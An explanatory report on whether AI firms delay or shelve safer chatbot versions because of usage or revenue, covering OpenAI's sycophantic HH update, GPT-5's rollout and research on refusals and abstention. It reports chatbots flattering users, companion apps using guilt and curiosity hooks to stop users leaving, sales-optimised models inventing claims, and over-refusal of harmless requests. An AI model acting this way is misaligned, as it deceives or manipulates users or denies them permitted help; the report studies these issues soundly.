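# When AI firms delay or withhold safer versions of their products because they hurt usage or revenue

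## What does it mean for a firm to hold back a safer version?

Companies that sell AI chatbots revise them often, and a revision can change how a chatbot responds to people as well as how well it works. A new version may flatter users less, say more readily when it doesn't know something, suggest a break after a long session, or watermark its output so that others can trace it. Some of these changes lead people to use the product less, rate it lower or spend less on it.

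A *safer version* is a model, setting or feature that the firm had reason to think would cause less harm than the one it shipped or kept. A firm *holds back* that version when it withholds it from users or provides it late, in weakened form or only on request. The *safety cost* is the usage, revenue or performance the firm would lose by shipping the safer version, plus any added computing expense. It is hard to establish whether, and how often, AI firms hold back safer versions because of that cost, since they publish little about these decisions.

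### How an update reaches users

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the standard model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made and judged them. Engineers start with a base model, which has been trained to predict text, and fine-tune it on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. Engineers choose how much each signal counts, so they partly decide how to balance pleasing users against other aims before anyone tests the finished model.

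Firms also make many candidates for a single update. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a 2025 update for which engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes. The handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests went on to trials with users.

Before those trials, OpenAI tests a candidate on fixed sets of questions, and experienced staff chat with it to judge how it feels, which the company calls a "vibe check". The candidate also has to pass safety tests. In early 2025, the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mainly to track progress. That May, it promised to treat deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI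 has since expanded its methods, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior.

The trial with users is an *A/B test*, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference between large groups probably comes from the version, not from who is in each group. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use.

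The results go to a *launch review*, the internal decision on whether to release a tested version to all users. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which presents the decision rules behind experiments at the music service Spotify, separates success metrics, which must improve, from guardrail metrics, which must not worsen by more than a tolerated margin. Suppose a new chatbot version halves a harm and lowers daily use by 1%. If daily use is the success metric and harm is the guardrail, the version fails because use did not improve. If the roles are swapped, it passes, provided the firm tolerates a 1% loss in use. The choice of success metric can therefore lead a firm to hold back a safer version even if nobody at the review argues against safety.

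### Current metrics and who answers for them

*Current metrics* are the short-run numbers by which a firm judges a product. For a chatbot they include daily active users (how many different people use it on a given day), retention (the share who come back after a day, a week or a month), ratings, benchmark scores and revenue. They are short-run partly because a firm running an experiment needs metrics it can measure before the experiment ends. The textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) recommends such metrics and, ideally, a combined score that the firm believes will advance its long-term objectives, though that belief may be wrong. A test of a few weeks shows whether people came back, but much less about whether the product badly harmed a few of them.

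Different people in a firm are responsible for usage and safety. At OpenAI in 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley ran ChatGPT and tracked how many people returned each day or week. A team called Model Behavior handled the chatbot's tone, and Johannes Heidecke led the work on safety systems. That October, Turley directed all staff to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

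OpenAI reviews the gravest risks through a separate process. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for the most capable models, the leadership approves or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for formal estimates of the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its method for harmful manipulation was still at an early stage. OpenAI is therefore more likely to consider flattery and emotional dependence, which may well raise usage, in its ordinary launch review, alongside the usage figures.

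### Five forms of holding back

Imagine a firm called Wren that runs a general-purpose chatbot. It could hold back a safer version in any of these ways:

- Shelve: Wren tests a model that more often admits it does not know, sees ratings drop, and never releases it.
- Delay: Wren finishes a reminder to take breaks in March and launches it in December, after the sales season.
- Weaken: the reminder was to appear after one hour, and Wren ships it set to four.
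- Make optional: Wren offers a less flattering style as a setting and leaves it off by default.
- Reverse: Wren releases the less flattering model to everyone, loses users, and brings the old one back.

Some ways of holding back a safer version are more serious than others. An optional setting still reaches the people who look for it, and a delay of two weeks may matter little. Firms can also do each of these things for legitimate reasons. Engineers delay features to fix faults and tone down warnings that appear at the wrong moment, and outsiders can't tell these changes from ones made to protect usage or revenue.

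### The three-part test

A decision counts as holding back a safer version for commercial reasons if it meets three conditions:

1. A safer version existed, and the firm had evidence that it was safer.
2. The firm measured or expected a loss on a current metric.
3. That loss influenced the decision.

To count as holding back a safer version, a firm must have had evidence that the version was safer before it made the decision. The loss of usage or revenue must also have contributed to the decision, though it need not be the only reason. If Wren's honest model also crashed every hour, and Wren would have shelved it for that reason alone, the fall in ratings doesn't explain the decision.

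Influence is the hardest of these to show. Safety scores and A/B results leave dated, numerical records, but the reason for a decision may exist only in the minds of the people at a meeting, who may have had different reasons. The firm can nearly always cite another reason, such as slow responses, unfinished work or too many mistaken refusals, and it is often true. The metric is also ambiguous. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. On that view, a fall in retention is evidence of a worse product, and a manager who holds back a version because of it may sincerely believe they are protecting users. Direct admissions are rare, though OpenAI did write that it launched its April 2025 update, despite some testers' unease, because trial users had responded well.

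Two related kinds of conduct fall outside the test. A firm that releases a product without testing it for some harm may be careless, even reckless, but it has no safer version to hold back and no evidence to disregard. A firm that withholds a dangerous model altogether is doing nearly the opposite of holding back a safer one. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that from April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, strictly limited distribution of its Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic then released a successor in two forms. The public received Claude Fable 5, which is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with more restrictions, and the riskier Mythos 5 was kept from general use.

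### How far to trust the evidence

Sworn testimony and internal documents are the strongest evidence that a firm held back a safer version. A witness under oath risks a penalty for lying, and a memo from the week of the decision records what people thought before they had to defend their reputations. But lawyers and leakers choose which documents to release, and a single heated message may not reflect what the firm decided.

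Company statements come next. They are most credible when they hurt the company, as an admission of error does, and least credible when they explain a decision in a way that favors it. Reporting that draws on several insiders ranks below them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's newspaper article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Reliability varies within such an article. Theirs attributes an account of test results to four employees, but the report of one team's objection to a single member of that team. A claim that rests on one anonymous source ranks lower still, because readers cannot judge that person's position or motive and nobody has corroborated the account.

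A plaintiff's allegation ranks last because lawyers write a complaint to win a case, and no court has tested its claims when they file it. The allegation may still be true, and it can quickly rank higher if the lawsuit forces the firm to hand over documents that support it. This order is also only a default. For example, a detailed account from several insiders may deserve more belief than a bland press statement that contradicts it.

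### Why "more cautious" need not mean "safer"

The condition that a safer version existed is often hard to check, because a version that refuses more requests can be mistaken for a safer one. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as declining a request when a safe and plausible answer is possible. One older model, asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), replied that it could not help to harm any living being, "including a Python process".

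Judging a model's caution requires both the share of harmful requests it responds to without assisting harm and the share of harmless requests it refuses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both. In Anthropic's consumer app, Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5, did about equally well on harmful requests, at 99.53% and 99.54%, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.59% to 0.34%. Without the app's standing instructions, Fable 5.1 did worse on harmful requests, at 94.67% against 96.94%, and Fable 5 already refused so few harmless requests that there was almost no room for improvement. Knowing only that the new model "refuses less" is therefore not enough to tell the improvement in the app from the decline without its instructions.

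Wren tests its current model, A, on 100,000 requests, 1,000 of which are harmful. A helps with 50 of the harmful requests and refuses 495 (0.5%) of the 99,000 harmless ones. A more cautious candidate, B, helps with 48 harmful requests and refuses 5,940 (6%) of the harmless ones. In an A/B test, B lowers weekly retention by two percentage points, and according to its launch notes, Wren shelved B for that reason.

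The loss and its influence on the decision are both on record. But B refuses 5,447 more requests than A, and only two of those are harmful. A difference of two in a thousand could easily be chance. B also refuses ordinary questions about medicines or self-defense, which will leave some people worse off. Wren openly put retention first, but it did not hold back a safer version, because it had no good evidence that B was safer.

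A third candidate, C, helps with only 10 harmful requests, refuses no more harmless ones than A, and lowers retention by the same two points. If Wren shelves C because of the lost retention, all three conditions hold. A version between B and C might prevent 40 harmful answers but mistakenly refuse thousands of harmless requests. Whether that version is safer depends on how bad the 40 answers would have been. The judgment would be different for 40 insults than for 40 nerve agent recipes, and refusal rates don't measure that difference in severity.

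Real models vary about as widely as Wren's. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two error rates were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.032). Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B had both rates below 1%. The audit covers only English prompts and leaves out the proprietary models that most people use. Its figures for harmful compliance are also less reliable than those for over-refusal, because the two AI judges that graded the answers agreed closely on refusals (r = 0.990) but poorly on harm (r = 0.356).

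Two years earlier, Cui and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. Among 32 models, including proprietary ones, those that rejected more toxic prompts also rejected more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The two comparisons used different samples and different prompts, and the safe prompts in Cui's were particularly hard, since at least three leading models had already wrongly rejected each one. Neither correlation shows what happens when one developer makes one model stricter. Lowering the threshold at which a filter blocks a request will usually block more safe requests along with more toxic ones, but better training can weaken that link. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes training models on explanations of why a request is harmful, without the stock phrases of refusal. False refusals fell, while safety stayed comparable.

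Over-refusal also hurts business, so a firm that relaxes its safeguards under pressure from customers is not necessarily making its product less safe. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it knowingly blocked almost all biology questions, passing them to a less capable model, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that in August the company retrained the filter and cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly for everyday questions about health and schoolwork. It continued to block harmful requests and those that could serve either medicine or weapons. If the new filter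 catches the harmful requests the old one caught, the change did not weaken safety, but the public evidence for this is Anthropic's own testing.

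## Do safer chatbots lose users or money?

Outsiders seldom see how a safer version affects a chatbot's revenue. Researchers have instead mostly measured which of two answers people vote for, whether they say they would come back, and how long they keep chatting. The less safe behavior usually does better on these measures. Its advantage is modest for flattery and very large when the safer choice is a refusal, although many of the refusals people vote against probably protect nobody.

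### Less flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own good. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on thousands of personal questions and statements. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these cases, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

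The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants read about a dispute from the forum, imagined themselves in it, and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or, like the forum, found them at fault. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with either a critical chatbot or a sycophantic one, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

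After the live chat, participants who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and they were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the written scenarios, at 62% and 43% for feeling in the right and 28% and 21% for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. A developer with results like these would have good evidence that the less flattering model was safer.

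A firm that made its chatbot less sycophantic would also have reason to expect lower ratings. Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher and trusted the model 6% to 9% more. They also rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 13% higher. That figure compares average answers on a seven-point scale, not the number of users who returned, and in the live chat the gap was about 0.6 of a point. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes only two of the three experiments and gives slightly different numbers, with 1,604 participants and 50% more endorsement.

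The 13% probably overstates what a developer would lose by cutting flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and didn't test a neutral model, because people often took neutral replies as approval. A company that toned down its chatbot's flattery would seldom make it disapproving. A neutral model might lose few users because they would read its replies as approval, but for the same reason it might do little to correct their judgment. Participants in the experiments also stated their intentions just after one exchange about one dispute. Nobody observed whether they came back, and none of them had to decide whether to pay.

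Votes on LMArena suggest that people care less about a warm tone in other kinds of conversation. On this public website, formerly called Chatbot Arena, users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) used 85,257 of these contests to estimate how much each feature of an answer matters to voters. The fullest estimates imply that an answer with a positive tone, such as one that praises the question, would get about 51% of the votes against an otherwise equal neutral answer. In coding, the effect was close to zero or slightly negative. These results are compatible with the experiments, because praising a question is much milder than endorsing someone's conduct in a quarrel.

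### Plain goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Many earn more from advertisements, subscriptions and in-app purchases when people use them longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six popular apps, and end each one with a farewell. Two coders judged whether the app's reply used guilt, curiosity, a show of force or another tactic to keep the user from leaving.

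In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did. The share was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.ai, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter. The audit doesn't establish whether the firms intended this behavior, since on Character.ai, for example, users create the characters.

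To test whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot it had built, then say goodbye. The chatbot either wished them a calm day or used one of five tactics from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

After the plain goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. The most effective tactic was a hook, in which the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. It kept people for 98 seconds and drew 3.6 messages. The weakest tactic, a plea that the chatbot existed solely for the user, still kept them for 42 seconds. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement fits the message counts. With the hook, time rose about sixfold, a gain of 82 seconds.

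Statistical tests suggested that participants stayed because of curiosity and anger, and showed no role for enjoyment. The team also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say that they would quit the app and speak badly of it. People also saw a greater risk of legal liability for the app's maker. These effects were strongest when the language was needy or coercive.

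A plain goodbye therefore shortens sessions but may improve retention. Its effect on revenue depends on how the app earns money. An app that shows advertisements can earn money from another 82 seconds. If users pay a flat monthly fee, the firm pays for the computing behind every extra message and gains only if the user stays subscribed longer. De Freitas and colleagues observed what people did, which is better evidence than what people say they intend to do. But their participants were paid volunteers in a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot, and a subscriber who gets such replies every evening for a month may react differently.

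### Refusals

Of the safety measures in chatbots, refusals most clearly displease users. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 contests from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers to the same request. Pasch used a classifier, trained on 3,500 answers hand-labeled for the project, to separate ethical refusals, which decline a request as harmful or improper, from technical refusals, in which the model lacks the information or ability to answer. For example, a model without access to live data might give a technical refusal when asked for the current gold price.

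Ordinary answers won 36% of their contests, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Many contests ended in ties, and ordinary answers won only slightly more often than they lost. Technical refusals won 13% of their contests against ordinary answers, and ethical refusals won 4%.

That is a large loss for each refusal but a small one overall, because ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of responses. If a model refused at that rate, its total win rate would have been about 0.7 percentage points higher had its refusals won as often as ordinary answers. But people who send many borderline requests get most of the refusals, so they have the most reason to switch to another chatbot.

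Many of these refusals were probably unnecessary. Pasch ran the refused requests through an OpenAI tool that detects harmful content, and it flagged only 30% of them. The rest included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters were somewhat more forgiving when the tool had flagged the request. Ethical refusals won 11% of those contests, compared with 7% of the others. They won 15% to 17% when the request involved illegal activity or hate. The tool misses subtle harms, so some of the unflagged requests may have warranted a refusal. Still, part of the apparent penalty for safety in these votes is a penalty for over-refusal, which developers can reduce with little or no loss of safety, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 in its consumer app.

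Users usually vote against a refusal even when it is justified. Their votes are a poor measure of a product's worth in these cases because they leave out the people the refusal protects, such as those who would have received the scam email a user asked for.

The wording of a refusal matters too. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 8% of the time on average, and those that were longer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) had a win rate nine percentage points higher. Longer refusals tend to give reasons or suggest alternatives, but this is a correlation, and voters on the site favor longer answers in general. Answers that included an ethical warning but still attempted the task did much better than refusals, winning 27% of contests with ordinary answers. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a separate user study, found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and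 partial compliance the mildest. How the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, and the user's intent for almost none. Partial compliance is riskier than an explained refusal because it can reveal some of what the refusal was meant to protect, so a better reception does not show that a firm has kept the same level of safety.

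A firm's loss also depends on what its rivals allow. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses LMArena votes to model how moderation policies affect market shares. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but kept larger shares because their answers were better. Their strictness let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. In a simulation where all models followed the same policy, the market could become more concentrated in favor of the proprietary ones. Some of the business a firm loses by refusing therefore goes to more permissive competitors, and the loss would shrink if they refused as well.

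### Saying "I don't know"

A model *abstains* when it says it does not know instead of guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep making confident false statements partly because training and tests reward guessing. They compare the models to students facing hard exam questions.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than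 wrong. With a penalty of three points, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Suppose Wren tests two models on 1,000 factual questions, and both know the answers to 600. On the other 400, one model guesses and gets 40 right by luck, while the other abstains. The guesser scores 64% with 360 false answers, and the abstainer scores 60% with none. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the guesser first, so the safer model scores four percentage points lower on a metric in current use before any user has tried it. If the leaderboard subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would score 280 points and the abstainer 600.

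Scoring answers differently does not necessarily solve the problem. WildBench, a test built from real users' chats, grades answers on a ten-point scale. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the WildBench rubric still suggests a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor fabrications. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests would be enough, and they want to change how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored. Until those benchmarks change, a firm that trains its model to abstain will tend to rank below firms that don't.

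A safer chatbot need not be much less useful. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to reward models for saying "I don't know" as well as for answering correctly. Developers could change the size of the reward to choose how much accuracy to give up for fewer wrong answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments used test questions, including competition mathematics, so they do not show how customers would react.

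People disagree about whether users would tolerate a chatbot that often admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations undermine trust. If they do, a chatbot that admits ignorance should keep more of its users over time. But users may mainly want an answer and switch to whichever chatbot gives them one.

LMArena votes give some support to the pessimistic view that safer chatbots lose users. Caoui had an AI judge label each answer as assertive, neutral or tentative. The tentative label covered phrases such as "This might help" as well as "I don't know". Voters preferred neutral answers to tentative ones on every kind of task. The average estimate implies that a tentative answer would get about 45% of the votes against an otherwise equal neutral one. A model could make up for that by scoring roughly six points higher on Caoui's 100-point index of benchmark performance. Voters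 also liked assertive answers slightly less than neutral ones, so they were not simply rewarding confidence.

A flat "I don't know" would probably do worse than a hedged answer. The technical refusals in Pasch's data are a closer match, because they include cases where the model lacks the information to answer, and they won 16% of contests against 36% for ordinary answers. Neither figure settles the dispute, because people on the site vote as soon as they have read the answers, when a confident falsehood may look just like a fact. They may learn the truth only after they have booked the wrong train or cited a court case that does not exist, and the votes don't capture what they think then. Wren's guessing model gives nine false answers for every lucky correct one, a rate that may be acceptable to someone playing a trivia game but not to a pharmacist.

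### When sales become the training signal

Commercial pressure can also change the product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to sell products, win votes and attract social media engagement in three simulated contests.

A model might write several advertisements for the same kettle, one of which mentions a safety certificate that the kettle does not have. If simulated buyers choose that advertisement slightly more often, and training makes the chosen text more likely, later advertisements will contain more invented certificates, even though nobody asked the model to lie. The same can happen with any claim that an audience likes and cannot check.

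In El and Zou's simulations, sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior. The models shifted toward these behaviors even when instructed to stay truthful.

These increases are relative, so the largest may start from a low base. Simulated audiences may also be easier to fool than real ones, and they cannot return a product or leave a bad review. Deception may not explain the whole gain in sales, since the optimized advertisements may also have been better written. A seller who removed the lies but kept the good writing might lose much less than 6.3%.

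The result still matters for chatbots because OpenAI trains its models partly on users' approval. If users cannot tell a flattering or invented answer from a good one, training on their approval can make a model less safe even if no one decides to withhold a safer version. A later version that corrected the problem would then do worse in an A/B test.

### Do buyers pay for reliability?

People value chatbots that get things right. Caoui's estimates imply that a model scoring ten points higher on knowledge tests than an otherwise equal model would win about 59% of the votes between them. The advantage held for every kind of request. Caoui also estimated that the benefit an average user gets from chatbots grew by $37 to $53 a month between July 2024 and July 2025, and attributed 61% of the growth to more capable models and much of the rest to tone, layout and readability. The dollar amounts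 rely on a survey of what people say the service is worth to them, and most users pay nothing.

However, knowledge tests usually count right answers, so Caoui's results show demand for a chatbot that knows more, but not whether people would pay for one that knows the same amount and admits what it doesn't know.

Trust may also help sell a product. Jennifer Zou surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026). Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, and 66% trusted it more than Gemini. Claude also had the largest share of users on a paid plan, at 34%, compared with 32% for ChatGPT and 18% for Gemini. This is only weak evidence that trust increases sales, because the lead over ChatGPT is two percentage points, and Claude's main users have higher incomes than Gemini's and rely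 on it heavily for coding, which could explain why they pay. Greater trust had also not brought Claude a large share of the market. It was the main assistant of 7% of respondents, compared with 58% for ChatGPT.

Respondents to Zou's survey also chose between hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price and in how the company handled their data. The feature they valued most, at $11.20 a month, was a promise that no human would review their conversations. People tend to overstate what they would pay in hypothetical choices, and none of the plans offered fewer false answers. Still, the results suggest that some customers would pay more for a safeguard they can understand.

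Employers may be more likely to pay for reliability, because they deal with the consequences when an assistant's mistake ends up in a contract or a client's accounts. They already pay for many subscriptions. In Zou's data, 72% of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot came from an employer or school, compared with 21% for ChatGPT. The data don't show why those employers and schools chose those products.

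### From votes and visits to revenue

None of these measures can be converted directly into revenue. LMArena voters pay nothing and lose no saved conversations when they prefer another model. Caoui notes that they also include many researchers and engineers. Their votes show which answer people like at first sight. Revenue also depends on the share of users who pay. Caoui cites a 2025 Financial Times report that about 5% of ChatGPT's users subscribed. Zou's 32% is much higher, but it covers only people in the United States and includes plans provided by employers and schools.

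Suppose Wren's subscribers pay $20 a month and 95% of them renew each month. The average subscriber then stays for 20 months (1/0.05) and brings in $400. If a safer version permanently cut the renewal rate to 94%, the average stay would fall to about 17 months (1/0.06), and revenue per subscriber would fall by 17%, to about $333.

Now suppose the safer version doesn't affect renewals but makes free users send 3% fewer messages. Usage would fall, but Wren would lose no subscription revenue at first and would spend less on computing. Wren might lose revenue later if fewer free users went on to subscribe, or immediately if it showed them advertisements.

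A manager therefore needs to know how a safer chatbot affects renewals, and votes and ratings on a seven-point scale don't measure that. Developers can measure it in their own A/B tests, at least over the short run.

The figures below give the less safe version first.

| Comparison | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing or critical reply | Stated likelihood of returning | 13% higher average rating for the endorsing reply | Cheng and colleagues |
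| Curiosity hook or plain goodbye | Observed time after the farewell | 98 or 16 seconds | De Freitas and colleagues |
| Ordinary answer or ethical refusal | Share of contests won | 36% or 8% | Pasch |
| Ordinary answer or technical refusal | Share of contests won | 36% or 16% | Pasch |
| Neutral or tentative answer | Share of votes, calculated from estimates | About 55% or 45% | Caoui |
| Sales text after or before optimization | Simulated sales | 6.3% higher after optimization | El and Zou |

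## What has OpenAI done when safety and usage pulled ChatGPT in different directions?

Outsiders know more than usual about four of OpenAI's decisions on ChatGPT because employees talked to reporters, internal documents leaked and, in one case, the company published a long account of its mistake. The decisions concerned an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering, the less flattering model that followed it, a system that sent hard questions to slower models, and a watermark for text.

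### The update called HH

Engineers hoped the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would improve the model's science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition, and they were also working on its memory. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it each day.

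HH did worse in the vibe check run by the Model Behavior team. According to one member, the team said that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy among the behaviors ChatGPT should avoid. OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on April 24 and finishing the next day.

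Complaints began immediately. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI toned HH down by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

Within days, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer post-mortem on May 2, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because ratings can favor agreement, training pushed the model to agree with users. The A/B test was unlikely to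 catch the error because it also relied partly on users' approval.

OpenAI's launch review had no test for sycophancy. The company was still working on one, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The newspaper's account and the company's differ on how clearly testers warned of sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, though some testers worried more about tone and style and some said the model felt "slightly off". The employees who described the Slack channel remembered a discussion of sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but recorded only a concern about tone in the formal review.

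This difference affects whether HH meets the three-part test. OpenAI could have left the March version in place, but it would have given up the rise in daily returns. The company has admitted that it launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and that this was "the wrong call". The condition about prior evidence is the doubtful one. If the testers had only a vague unease about style, HH was mainly a failure of testing. If they had identified flattery as the problem and managers overrode them, OpenAI held back a safer version because of its current metrics. Even by its own account, the company had some warning from experts and set it aside in favor of users' approval, so HH is at least a borderline case.

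OpenAI promised to change how it reviews launches. Problems with personality or reliability could block a launch based on testers' judgment or rough measurements, even if A/B test results were good. OpenAI would also add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce the known limitations of even small updates. Under these rules, a version like HH could fail review despite doing well in its A/B test. OpenAI would still decide how much concern was enough to stop a launch.

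### The return to GG

The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and staff called it GG. It was also flattering, though the company publicly described its behavior as more balanced. After HH's release, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

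In some respects this decision fits the test better than the release of HH. By then OpenAI knew its recent updates were too flattering, and it had older versions to return to. The reporters say it stopped at GG because it expected a loss in performance, which counts as a safety cost.

However, the evidence is weaker than for HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say who gave them that reason, and OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't discuss the choice between GG and older versions. OpenAI also hasn't published a measurement of how much less an older version flattered people. Going back to an older version also had drawbacks beyond the commercial ones, because a chatbot that is worse at mathematics gives some users wrong answers, which can also do harm.

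OpenAI said at the time that it was testing new fixes, which might have removed the flattery and kept the gains. If so, it delayed a safer version rather than abandoning one. Users waited until August for a new default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The count doesn't show how many of these crises GG contributed to, or how many an older version would have avoided.

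### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside tests later supported the claim that it was safer. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the specific condition instead of a generic recommendation to contact a crisis line. It still failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises but still responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to a chatbot.

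OpenAI shipped GPT-5, a safer model, to everyone and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users disliked GPT-5 because they found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon let paying users choose GPT-4o again, until it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, the safer GPT-5 remained the default, and only subscribers could switch back. OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be less validating, so it had good reason to think GPT-4o was the riskier choice even before the outside comparisons appeared. It also had a commercial reason to please subscribers who might cancel, though no public figures show how many did or threatened to.

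There was also a case that bringing back GPT-4o served users. People who relied on it for comfort had lost it without warning, which can itself cause distress. Many others preferred its style, and adults can reasonably expect some say in the tools they pay for. But the people who most wanted GPT-4o back probably included those most attached to it, for whom constant validation may be most harmful. A gradual withdrawal with a published end date would have addressed the distress of a sudden loss without leaving the model on sale for half a year.

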